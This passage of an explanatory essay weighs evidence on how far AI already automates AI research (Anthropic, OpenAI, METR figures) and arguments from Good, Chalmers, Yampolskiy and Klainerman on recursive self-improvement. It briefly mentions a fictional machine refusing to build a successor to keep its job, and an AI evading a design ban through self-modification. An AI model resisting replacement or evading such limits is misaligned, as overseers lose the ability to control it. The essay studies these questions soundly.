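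AI could speed research up a great deal well before it automated research completely, so such a survey does not show that AI was contributing little. METR (2026) raised this objection to a similar argument in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and recommended larger samples and a wider choice of answers. The size of the speed-up is separate from the degree of autonomy, but the companies have published measures that combine the two in different proportions.

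### Counting code

The best known of these measures is the share of code that AI writes. According to Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The Decoder reports that the company's leaders put the share above 90% when they include scripts and experimental code, much of which is never merged.

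The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. When code is easier to produce, people also ask for more low-value code. For example, an engineer who once would have put up with a clumsy chart now has Claude build an interactive one, which increases the amount of code far more than the chart's value.

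Eightfold growth probably still reflects a real gain in productivity. In a July METR note, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate is for individuals, not the whole company, so the calculation about faster and slower halves of the work applies to it too.

Merged code is a better measure than raw output because it has at least passed some kind of review. Code that passes its automatic tests may still be something a maintainer would not want to maintain long term. METR found in March that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing fixes that recent AI agents wrote for bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Engineers at Anthropic catch such problems because they direct the work and review the result instead of typing the code themselves.

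### Work that Claude "leads"

In September Anthropic published an index that comes closer to measuring how much humans direct the work. It estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a list of complaints about the company from a critic, Nathan Calvin, which includes this figure and the company's deals for $500 billion worth of compute.

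The word "leads" suggests more independence than Anthropic's definition requires. At this level of automation, which Anthropic labels AL4, Claude takes the lead but people still supervise. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work, so Claude in effect helped measure its own contribution. If Anthropic first hands over the work Claude can most easily lead, the 26% that Claude leads now will be easier than the rest, and the last few per cent may include most of the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

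Even so, generous marking can't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless the marking became much more generous during that time. The index also fits what METR found in the same period. If Claude leads about a quarter of the work under supervision, people lead most of the rest, and a researcher METR interviewed would naturally describe AI as an assistant.

### OpenAI's research intern

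In September 2026, OpenAI said in a post called "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying that it is making strong progress.

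An intern is a modest comparison, and OpenAI's own data suggest that this one needs a fair amount of supervision. Help Net Security, in "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI", reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A task can therefore count as a success for the AI even when a person had to step in. The figure leaves out failed tasks, including any that failed because nobody intervened. It also can't be compared directly with the definition of the intern, since an agent may do several days of a person's work in six hours. How close the intern is to working alone depends on what the interventions were. Approving access to a dataset is a formality, but pointing out that the experiment can't answer the question is most of a supervisor's job.

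Anthropic's index and OpenAI's intern share a weakness because each company chose the definition, did the measuring and reported the result. Both companies want investors to believe that automated research is coming, but they also have some reason to play it down because governments are paying attention to the same numbers. METR found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, so company figures can also be too low.

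### Research without an answer key

An independent test produced less favorable results. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the papers had been written for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the agents' results and rejected them in both cases. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

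Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Both models also now have more capable successors, so the failure in July doesn't show that agents can't do open-ended research in November 2026. The study is useful because it shows where the agents failed. They could build and run the experiments, which until recently was most of the labour in a machine-learning paper, but the finished work didn't answer the question well enough for an expert to accept it.

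Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents, came close to solving the problem of weak models supervising stronger ones. They did better than two people who had tried the same problem, but the comparison isn't fair because the agents had far more working time. Their work is still a real research result on a problem that people had not solved, so it is evidence against the claim that AI does only the routine parts of research.

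The alignment agents could check their own progress, which the agents in the Kirgis study could not. The other measures also concentrate on work that is easy to check. METR limited its estimate of a doubling to well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's intern does well-defined ones. So the evidence for fast progress comes mostly from work that is easy to check, while the evidence that AI still depends on people comes mostly from work that is harder to check. How much of AI research is easy to check remains an open question, as does whether people can make more of it easy to check by writing better tests. If they can, AI will be able to do more kinds of work without supervision, although for a while this will depend on people who are good at writing tests.

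### What people still do

People choose the research problems. OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities." Anthropic gave its alignment agents the question they worked on, and Kirgis and colleagues took theirs from human researchers. The choice of question can save or waste months of a laboratory's time, even if the agents write code quickly.

People also judge the results. Engineers review code changes, and managers decide whether a new model is fit for release. This work takes up more of the day as agents produce more. An engineer whose agents merge eight times as much code must either review eight times as much or review less carefully. A company whose engineers reviewed less carefully would have reduced human direction without anyone deciding to.

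People also decide which experiments get compute. Every large experiment uses chips that could have gone to another, so whoever assigns them has to judge which ideas are most likely to work. If an agent proposes a hundred changes to the training method and a committee picks the three that get a proper trial, the committee has made the important choice.

AI now contributes to several of the seven kinds of work that go into a frontier model, but unevenly. At Anthropic, it does most of the coding. AI also helps gather data and run experiments, and agents have done much of the training that follows pretraining on models smaller than the frontier. Its known contributions to pretraining itself are small, like AlphaEvolve's 1% saving. No developer has shown an AI building a complete successor, from the first idea to the finished model.

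AI systems have moved less toward working without human direction. The clearest sign of movement is the rise in work that Claude leads, but people still supervise that work. If everyone left Anthropic tomorrow, its agents could presumably keep writing code and running experiments for some time, but the work would eventually falter because no one would decide which results were worth building on. It is harder to say how soon that would happen. The best evidence is probably in internal documents on autonomous research that METR was able to read but that are not public.

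## Does surpassing humans come before or after the ability to design AI?

AI already beats people at many tasks, even though people still choose its research problems and judge the results. Whether AI could surpass people altogether while still relying on them in this way depends partly on what "surpass" means. The word has at least four meanings in these debates, and the claim that AI must first be able to build AI is more plausible under some than others.

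### Four meanings of "surpass"

AI surpasses people in the weakest sense if it beats them at a single task. It does not need to be able to build AI on its own to do this. AlphaZero played chess better than any person, but it could only play that and two other board games, and could not design a neural network.

A higher standard for surpassing humans is doing most paid intellectual work better than people do. Very few people who do such work design AI. An AI could outdo accountants, translators, lawyers and radiologists and still be a mediocre AI researcher, so this standard doesn't by itself require AI to be able to build AI. In practice the two abilities might arrive close together, because much paid intellectual work involves programming, statistics or reading technical papers, and AI research involves all three. Reaching this standard might also require AI researchers that are themselves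 AIs. But these are guesses about how AI will develop, and they don't follow from the definition of "surpass".

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) set a higher standard by defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing AI is an intellectual activity, so such a machine must be better at it than the best human designer. If surpassing humans means meeting this standard, AI cannot do so without being very good at designing AI.

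Good's definition, though, compares the machine with one person at a time, and no one person can build a frontier model. In the most demanding sense, surpassing humans means outdoing all of humanity working together, with its laboratories and libraries. A machine could be far better than the best AI researcher at every part of the job and still accomplish less than a company with 2,000 researchers. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference. But if Salvaggio is right that copies of one model lack the variety of a human team, a thousand copies might accomplish much less than a thousand times what one does.

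This problem would not arise for a machine that surpassed all of humanity working together. If people built it, and it is better at designing AI than all of them combined, then it can design an AI at least as capable as itself. If it can also run the training without help, that is autonomous AI generation. The claim is therefore better supported under the most demanding meaning of surpassing humans than under Good's.

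### Good's argument

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few lines. It has five steps:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
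5. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step is a definition, so nobody can dispute it, although it's possible that no machine will ever meet it. The second is hard to deny as long as "designing" doesn't include manufacturing the chips. The third does not follow from the first two, which show only that the machine could design better machines than a person could, while an explosion requires it to design a machine better than itself.

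Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap by adding the premise that people designed the first machine that is better than people at designing machines. This machine can design something better than the best machine people can design. Since people designed it, it can therefore design something better than itself. The argument depends on the designers being human, because a machine designed by another AI might already be better than anything people could design. Being a better designer than people would then not show that it could improve on itself.

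The fourth step also assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in the ability to design the next machine, and that the machines will use that ability. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he did not argue for the first assumption. On the second, he only briefly answered the objection that a machine might refuse to design a better one.

Good wrote, "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", but he expected people to build the first one. He thought they would probably use a very large artificial neural network and teach it with positive and negative reinforcement, much as adults teach a child. He thought they could get past human level by spending more on a method that already worked. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since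 it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

He offered no evidence for the figure of double the cost, and he underestimated the difficulty, since he thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Until the first one existed, he suggested, the best intellectual work might come from people and machines in very close partnership, with the people supplying the imagination and the machines doing the routine calculation quickly and accurately.

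*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, reports that Good had described the intelligence explosion as early as 1959. It also quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In Good's account, AI surpasses people first and then builds AI, so his work does not support the claim that AI must build AI before it can surpass people.

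### The reverse order

Yudkowsky's seed AI reverses Good's order, because it can improve AI before it surpasses people. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a version that probably starts with minimal intelligence and reaches human-level reasoning or better by repeatedly rewriting its own source code.

Yudkowsky argues that a program less intelligent than its programmers could improve itself even when they could not improve it, partly because people are poorly equipped for programming. They have eyes for seeing but no comparable sense for code, so an AI with such a sense built in might program better than they do even if its general intelligence was fairly primitive. It could also run very fast, never get bored and use any extra computers its developers bought.

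Yudkowsky still expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving in the early stages. He thought self-improvement would begin to matter only once the system had a fair amount of general intelligence, so people would first have to build an already capable system.

Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) doubt that a system far below human level could design AI. They suggest that, if predictions about the coming decades prove right, human intelligence may be the lowest level capable of engineering a new type of intelligence, just as it is the lowest level that has formed a civilisation. This is a reasonable first guess, but it rests on a single case. Chimpanzees have not built AI, but they also lack writing, schools and a large body of existing research, all of which an AI could get from people. An AI's abilities can also be uneven. A coding agent may know more programming languages than any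 engineer and still have worse judgment than a new graduate about which experiment to run.

AI development today has features of both orders. Companies use models to help build the next models before those models surpass the best human researchers, which is how a seed AI would begin, but people still direct the work, as they do in Good's account. If this continues, AI may surpass people after doing a large and growing share of the work, with no clear moment when it became able to build AI alone.

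### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers, a philosopher, divides the path more finely. In his terminology, AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has a premise for each stage:

1. There will be AI, before long.
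2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes there are no "defeaters", his term for things that prevent intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect the first stage. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

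To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If engineers reached human level with machine learning, they could probably improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. A program written by hand would probably have room for improvement too. Human reproduction is not extendible, at least without genetic engineering, because parents can't reliably produce a genius by doing any part of it better. Brain emulation may not be either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as the original.

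In Chalmers's argument, people extend the method that produced AI to create AI+, which is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Chalmers writes that "we will have the capacity to extend the method", and Prinz (2013), who criticises the argument, reads this step the same way. AI+ therefore exists before any AI has had to design another.

In Chalmers's argument, AI has to take over the designing only in the last stage, from AI+ to AI++. He calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and supposes that each system creates a significantly more intelligent one. His crucial assumption is a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds for enough generations, the sequence reaches AI++.

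Chalmers allows for other orders. He says AI₀ may be "human or artificial", and that the recursive path could in principle start with a system far below human level, as long as that system could improve itself or design better ones. But he adds that people are the clearest example of this capacity, and that it is not obvious anything less intelligent has it.

Chalmers argues that a series of AI designers would lead to AI++, the last stage. If he is right, AI designers are sufficient for reaching it, but that does not show they are necessary. People might also get there by extending the same method for longer, though presumably more slowly. Whether they could depends on how far the method extends, and a method that works well up to human level could stop working soon after.

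### Necessary by definition and necessary as a cause

If surpassing people means surpassing them in every intellectual activity, there is a short argument that AI cannot do it without being able to design AI:

1. Designing AI is an intellectual activity.
2. Anything that surpasses people in every intellectual activity surpasses them in that one.
3. People can design AI.
4. Therefore anything that surpasses people in every intellectual activity can design AI.

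The argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny, so surpassing people in this sense includes being able to design AI. That makes the ability *necessary by definition*. It would be *necessary as a cause* only if it had to come first and help bring about the outcome, because nothing else could take its place.

An AI that surpasses people in every intellectual activity must be able to design AI, because that is one of those activities. It doesn't follow that the AI needed this ability earlier. A woman who speaks every official language of the European Union must speak Portuguese, but she may have learned it last. It need not have helped her learn Finnish, and she may never have used it outside a classroom. Similarly, the AI could have gained the ability to design AI on the last day of its training, entirely through the work of human engineers, and it might never design anything.

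The same argument works for any other intellectual activity. If writing limericks is an intellectual activity, then AI will not surpass people at every such activity until it can write better limericks than they can. Yet people don't treat AI's skill at limericks as a sign of how soon it will surpass them. Those who single out AI research believe that it leads to further abilities, which writing limericks doesn't. That may well be true, but the definition doesn't support it.

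Confusing the two kinds of necessity makes the claim look stronger than it is. The short argument is nearly impossible to reject, but it is consistent with AI research being automated at the same time as AI becomes dangerous. Someone who accepts the argument might wrongly conclude that AI research must be automated years before anything dangerous can happen.

### Testing the claim on imaginary AIs

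Suppose an AI is better than any person at everything intellectual except AI research. It proves harder theorems than any mathematician and writes better novels than any novelist, but its ideas for improving training methods are worse than a typical graduate student's. It is not ultraintelligent by Good's definition, but most people would still say that it had surpassed them, and for most purposes they would be right. The short argument requires AI to surpass people in *every* intellectual activity, so it fails if AI surpasses them in nearly every one.

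It is not clear how an AI could surpass humans in other fields but remain poor at AI research. Chalmers allows that more intelligent systems "need not be better designers", so the idea is not contradictory. But AI research consists largely of mathematics, programming and the design of experiments, and this AI is superhuman at all of them. If it lacked the judgment to pick promising ideas when results are slow to arrive, it would probably be bad at other sciences too. The most likely explanation is that its developers deliberately kept everything about AI research out of its training. In that case, it might catch up quickly once someone gave it the textbooks, so this weakness would not be reassuring for long.

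Suppose an AI is superhuman at AI research and nothing else. It can build AI without people, but it can't draft a contract or diagnose a patient. Being able to build AI is therefore different from surpassing people in most work, and whether one leads to the other depends on what the AI can build.

Chalmers works this out without assuming there is a single thing called intelligence. Let *G* measure some capacity, such as programming ability, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest *G* of any system that *x* can create. Suppose people can create a system whose *G* is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1. Suppose also that whenever *G* rises by some factor, *G*′ rises by at least the same factor. Then that system can create one whose *G* is at least δ times its own, and after *n* generations *G* is at least δⁿ times the human level. A hundredfold increase takes at most log 100 / log δ generations,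 rounded up, which is 7 if every generation doubles *G* and 49 if every generation adds 10%. If the gains halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, *G* never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

The argument so far covers only growth in the capacity for AI research. Chalmers points out that another ability that matters to people, such as legal reasoning, will grow with it only if the two are correlated in the right way, but the correlation can be indirect. The AI researcher doesn't have to become a better lawyer if it can *build* better lawyers. Human engineers already do something equivalent. The people who built AlphaZero were far worse at chess than it was, though they could use the rules of chess to determine who had won. An AI that knew nothing of law would need some reliable way to recognise good legal work, and it might have to get this from people.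 With that help, an AI that specialises in AI research could lead to AI that surpasses people generally, so the ability to design AI would come first, as the claim describes.

Suppose a superintelligence's developers have never let it do AI research and give it only problems in medicine and physics, where it easily outperforms every research institute. It could design a better AI, but it never has. It has still surpassed people as fully as any other superintelligence, so actually designing AI cannot be part of what surpassing people means.

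The ban is what Chalmers calls a defeater. He also mentions wars, energy shortages and lack of interest, and says that the most likely defeaters concern motivation. Good knew of a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He didn't think this would be a serious obstacle, because the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. If the ban covered only the design of new systems, an AI could get around it in the same way, so the developers in the example would have to forbid self-modification too.

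The claim is about how the superintelligence came to exist, and the ban only affects what happens afterward. If people built it by extending their own methods, then no AI had to build AI first, so the ability was not a necessary cause. If people could never have built it that way, an earlier AI must have done some of the essential research before the ban. The example can't show which is true, because imagining that people built a superintelligence does not show that they could. Chalmers concedes that the human ability to create intelligence might stop at exactly human level, but he sees little reason to expect that.

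## The argument that people cannot build an AI that exceeds them

If the human ability to create intelligence did stop at the human level, any AI beyond that level would have to come from another AI. Autonomous AI generation would then be necessary as a cause. The argument has two premises:

1. People cannot take AI beyond the human level in general, whether they design it by hand or train it on human data.
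2. Only AI that improves AI could take it further.
3. Therefore AI will not surpass people in general until AI can improve AI without them.

The words "in general" are needed because nobody disputes that chess programs and similar software exceed people at particular tasks. The word "without" is harder to justify. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that teams of people and machines have done very well at chess and theorem proving, and says it would be surprising if they had no advantage in designing AI. Such a team would satisfy the second premise, since AI would be helping to improve AI, but people would still be involved.

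Many who expect an intelligence explosion reject the first premise, as Good did. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes a summary of the idea by François Chollet, an AI researcher who thinks no such explosion will happen. In that summary, too, the "seed AI" is already slightly better than people when it starts designing AI. The usual reasons for thinking people can't build such an AI concern how much designers understand and what training data contains.

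### Building what nobody understands

Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who works on black holes, gives the first reason in *AI and the doomsday scenario* (2026), where he asks how people who have no idea of their own design could design better versions of themselves. Yampolskiy calls a related problem the "complexity barrier". A squirrel can't understand how its own brain works, and perhaps no mind can. Even the simplest system able to improve itself might be too complicated to understand itself. A system that understood itself at first could lose that understanding as it grew, because its complexity might increase faster than its intelligence.

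Engineers can make an intelligent system without understanding it, so the limits of their understanding are not a serious obstacle to building an AI that exceeds them. They choose a network and a measure of error, and the training algorithm finds the weights. Nobody, including the people who trained it, can explain how a frontier model does most of what it does. Engineers only have to recognise that one version works better than another.

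Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) uses evolution, a process with no understanding, to answer what AI researchers call the "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine could improve itself without limit. The label came from experience with AM and Eurisko, two programs that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and 1980s, which made discoveries for a while and then stalled. Evolution faces the same difficulty, because every new structure it builds enlarges the range of structures it could try next. By that reasoning, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that something keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it.

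People have deliberately built game-playing programs that exceed them. AlphaZero's makers could not have beaten it at chess or told it how to win. Klainerman objects to calling such a program more intelligent than its makers. He says Stockfish would easily beat the people who wrote it, but they understood the task well enough to build a machine for it. It is reasonable to admire them for that, but as support for the first premise, the objection proves too much. If the makers always get the credit, then no machine that people build could surpass them, even one that cured every disease without their help.

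A better reply is that chess has a clear score. Evolution also had a test, since organisms either reproduced or didn't, and it had billions of years to apply it. General intelligence has no comparable test. These cases therefore don't refute a narrower version of the first premise, that people cannot build an AI that exceeds them at things they cannot score. It is uncertain how much that covers. Mathematicians can check proofs they would never have found, and readers can recognise a better novel than they could write, but it may take decades to find out whether a new scientific theory was worth having.

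### What human text leaves out

The second reason for the first premise is that language models learn from people. Let *p* be the probabilities with which people actually write each next token, and *q* the model's. The average error in pretraining is then

*H*(*p*) + *D*(*p*‖*q*)

*H*(*p*) measures how unpredictable human writing is, and no model can reduce it. *D* measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, and is zero only when they are identical. Pretraining therefore pushes a model toward writing exactly as people do, mistakes included, which looks very much like a ceiling at the human level.

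Training a model to predict human writing doesn't limit it to human ability. One reason is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a textbook prints a 300-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The writer started with the primes and multiplied them, which a computer does instantly, but a model that reliably predicted the primes would have to factor the number.

People also tend to make different mistakes from one another. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly and the rest give various wrong answers. An AI that imitates them perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 60%. If an engineer sets it to always choose its most probable answer, it will always answer that question correctly, even though 40% of the people it learned from did not. This fails when most people make the *same* mistake, and some of the most important discoveries correct such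 mistakes.

Klainerman's deeper objection to learning from text, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), is that people write ideas down after they have had them. Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Mozart wrote to his father that he had composed a piece but had not yet written it down. Klainerman argues that a model can learn from the paper or the score, but not from the act of imagination behind it.

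He is right about most published work, but models no longer learn only from that. Klainerman mentions in an endnote that some train on the outcomes of their own attempts at problems. Those attempts include false starts and corrections that no journal would print. Models also seem to learn a good deal from small amounts of written reasoning. Yang built a reasoning model by further training an existing one on just 1,000 difficult questions with the reasoning spelled out. None of this recovers what went on in Einstein's head, but that may not be necessary, since AlphaZero became the best chess player in the world without learning how grandmasters think.

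### Surpassing and outworking

Yang is more worried about a different limitation, one in his own results. He ends his thesis by asking whether a creation can surpass its creator or only outwork it. He thinks his systems only outworked people, because people produce better data and research ideas while AI makes up for lower quality with quantity.

In one experiment, Yang used his synthetic-text method to pretrain a model with three billion parameters. The model improved at question answering compared with one trained by repeating the original text, and the gain was about 43% of what 20 times as much original text would have given. In another experiment, language models proposed changes to a training method and an automated system tested them. The unmodified method produced a model that solved 48% of a set of mathematics problems. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas raised this to 64%, and another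 lowered it to 45.2%. He also tried rewarding a model for proposing ideas that worked, which improved its average idea but not its best one.

That last result fits the first premise rather well, because the model learned in training to avoid bad ideas but not to produce better ones than before. The result comes from small experiments with models that are now about a year old, so it's weak evidence about what larger efforts could do.

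Yang looks for something better than brute force in the history of physics. Einstein published his equations for gravity in 1915, and in 1917 he applied them to the whole universe. In the simplest case, where space is flat, they give

(*ȧ*/*a*)² = 8π*Gρ*/3

where *a* is the scale of distances in the universe, *ȧ* is how fast that scale is changing, *G* is the gravitational constant and *ρ* is the density of matter. If the universe is static, *ȧ* is zero, so *ρ* must be zero too. In other words, a static universe would have to be empty. Astronomers of the time believed the universe was static, and it plainly wasn't empty, so Einstein added a term, the cosmological constant, to make a static universe with matter possible. In 1929 Edwin Hubble published evidence that distant galaxies are moving away, as the original equations implied. Yang concludes that the equations were in a sense smarter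 than Einstein, though he calls the analogy suggestive and not rigorous.

Calling the equations smarter than Einstein is a stretch. They had a consequence that he rejected, but other people had to work it out, take it seriously and test it with telescopes. The story is still evidence against the idea that a creation can contain only what its creator already understands. It also illustrates how a perfect imitator would repeat a shared mistake, since a model trained only to predict what astronomers wrote in 1917 would have produced text describing a static universe.

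AI may be able to surpass people just by working faster. Hall calculated that if computers kept improving at their old pace, then ten years after the first human-level AI the same software would run 1,000 times as fast for the same money. It could read a book in a second and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, doubts that speed is enough. In an extract from his book *2062* on Scroll.in, he says that a dog with a faster brain would still dream of chasing squirrels, only more quickly. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that with thousands of years of training a dog might learn to play decent chess, which seems optimistic. A more direct answer is that speed multiplies whatever ability is already there, so a physicist sped up a thousandfold would be much more useful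 in a laboratory than a dog sped up by the same amount.

### Improving parts and sustaining a process

Klainerman accepts that a singularity requires AI to improve itself, but doubts that it will. His October essay argues that existing systems improve parts of themselves, while a singularity would need a process that keeps itself going. He discusses AlphaZero, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, and grants that the last two can improve some of the machinery they learn with. He also grants that the Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at modifying itself without anyone approving each change. But people set its goals and tests, and it has not shown the self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence that people call a singularity.

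Klainerman compares the problem with making life from chemicals, which scientists have been attempting for about seventy years. They have succeeded with some components. In 2010, a synthetic genome took control of a bacterial cell, and in 2026 researchers combined DNA replication with the production of membrane lipids. The difficulty is getting the components to sustain one another. Klainerman cites James Tour, a chemist and prominent critic of the field, who argues that researchers would not know how to assemble a working cell even if they had every molecule in pure form and any DNA sequences they wanted. Klainerman also mentions a lipid experiment in which adding one more compound sharply reduced the yield.

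The warning about components applies to AI. Two changes to a training method can each help separately but do nothing together, so a list of automated tasks doesn't add up to an automated laboratory. But Hall draws the opposite conclusion from the same biological facts. He observes that no factory can reproduce itself, and that if cells didn't do so constantly, someone might conclude that self-reproduction is impossible. Scientists' failure to make a living cell shows that the task is hard, but not that it is impossible, because cells exist.

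AI development also differs from the chemists' project because the chemists are trying to start a process from nothing, while AI laboratories already run one that improves AI, with people doing some of the work. Handing those people's jobs to AI one at a time is more like the 2010 experiment, in which the cell stayed alive while scientists replaced its genome, than like making a cell from scratch. Klainerman could fairly answer that the synthetic genome depended on machinery the cell already had, just as today's agents depend on human judgment, and that the last jobs left to people may be the hardest to hand over.

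He also asks what measure of error a machine could minimise to discover calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics. His August essay gives the example of epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy and Copernicus used to predict the positions of the planets. A computer that kept adding epicycles could have forecast eclipses very accurately without ever coming close to Newton's law of gravity. On this view, great advances require a new framework, and optimisation only gets better results from the old one.

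The epicycle machine fails because its programmer allowed it only to add epicycles. If it instead searched for the shortest program matching the observations, Newton's theory would have an advantage, because its single law replaces a great many circles. Hall describes an idealised version of this search called Solomonoff induction, which can in principle find any regularity in its data. No computer can carry it out exactly, and even rough versions are hopelessly slow on hard problems. It therefore doesn't show how to build a mechanical Newton, but it does show that such a machine could minimise program length. An objective also doesn't have to mention the discovery it leads to. For example, natural selection favoured leaving descendants, and it produced humans, who worked out general relativity.

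OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 has not changed Klainerman's mind. He accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but argues that the problems suited AI because other mathematicians had already formulated the questions and developed most of the relevant concepts. He contrasts Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who then explained why and thereby transformed algebra. In his view, AI has not yet done work like Galois's. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing definitions and conjectures. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible.

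Klainerman expects that, for the foreseeable future, people will keep making the improvements to AI that need new ideas or fundamental changes in design. This forecast doesn't rule out AI surpassing people, because enough human ideas might get it there. Klainerman rules it out because he thinks creativity depends on bodily experience, taste, faith and much else that doesn't seem reducible to calculation, and that in mathematics the mind explores a reality beyond the physical world. If he is right, the first premise is true, but an AI trying to design a better AI would face the same barrier. He in effect makes this point in a footnote to the August essay, where he extends his question about designing better versions of ourselves to machines that would do the designing.

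### Why one improvement may not lead to another

Walsh makes a more modest objection, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. His example is Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people. That skill did not improve its learning algorithm, so training it again from the beginning would take just as long. People still improved the algorithms by thinking hard about them.

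Yampolskiy replied in 2017 that a superintelligence must by definition be better than people at AI research too, but he still thought the objection was probably the strongest of Walsh's. A more useful reply is that the objection works best for tasks unrelated to AI. Transcribing Mandarin doesn't help anyone write a training algorithm, but programming does. AlphaEvolve made a small contribution to training Gemini, which is the kind of feedback that Deep Speech 2 lacked.

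The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks such feedback would soon fade. In his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), he compares Good's argument to St Anselm's proof of God, which critics say defines God into existence. He then imagines the human equivalent of recursive self-improvement, in which someone with an IQ of 100 works out how to raise it to 120, and at 120 sees how to raise it further. Nobody has done this. Perhaps it becomes possible only at an IQ of 300, but there is no evidence for that, or that one such step would lead to another.

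Human experience is a poor guide here, because people can't edit their own brains or make a thousand copies of themselves, change each one slightly and keep the best. Developers do something close to this with software every day, so Chiang's example from software is harder to dismiss. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer has a compiler that produces slow programs, and writes the source code for a better one. The old compiler translates that code into a new compiler, which produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. The programmer then has the new compiler translate its own source code, and gets a compiler that both runs fast and produces fast programs. According to a reader's notes on *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, Chiang points out that the process ends there. In Yampolskiy's illustration of a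 similar process, the first round might bring a 20% improvement and the second 3%, and further rounds would soon bring none.

Compilers stop improving because their job is to preserve what a program does. A compiler can make its own code run faster, but it can't produce a better method of compiling, so somebody has to write new source code for it to improve further. Language models can write source code, so the compiler's failure doesn't settle whether the code they write would keep getting better.

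Yampolskiy also reports a mathematical limit on programs that rewrite themselves. The algorithmic complexity of a program, *K*, is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reconstruct it. If a program *P*₁ rewrites itself without any outside information, a computer could reconstruct its *n*th version from *P*₁ and the number *n*, by running *P*₁ until it reaches that version. So *K*(*P*ₙ) can exceed *K*(*P*₁) by only about log₂ *n* bits, plus some smaller terms. After a million rewrites, log₂ *n* is roughly 20 bits, less than it takes to store a five-letter word as text.

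The theorem is correct, but complexity in this sense has little to do with ability. AlphaZero's training program was short compared with the network it produced, and if its random choices were fixed in advance, running the program again would reproduce that network. By this measure, the best chess player in the world was hardly more complex than the untrained network that moved at random, because the improvement came from computation. The limit also would not apply to an AI that ran experiments or read new data, since it would be taking in outside information.

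### Individuals and civilisations

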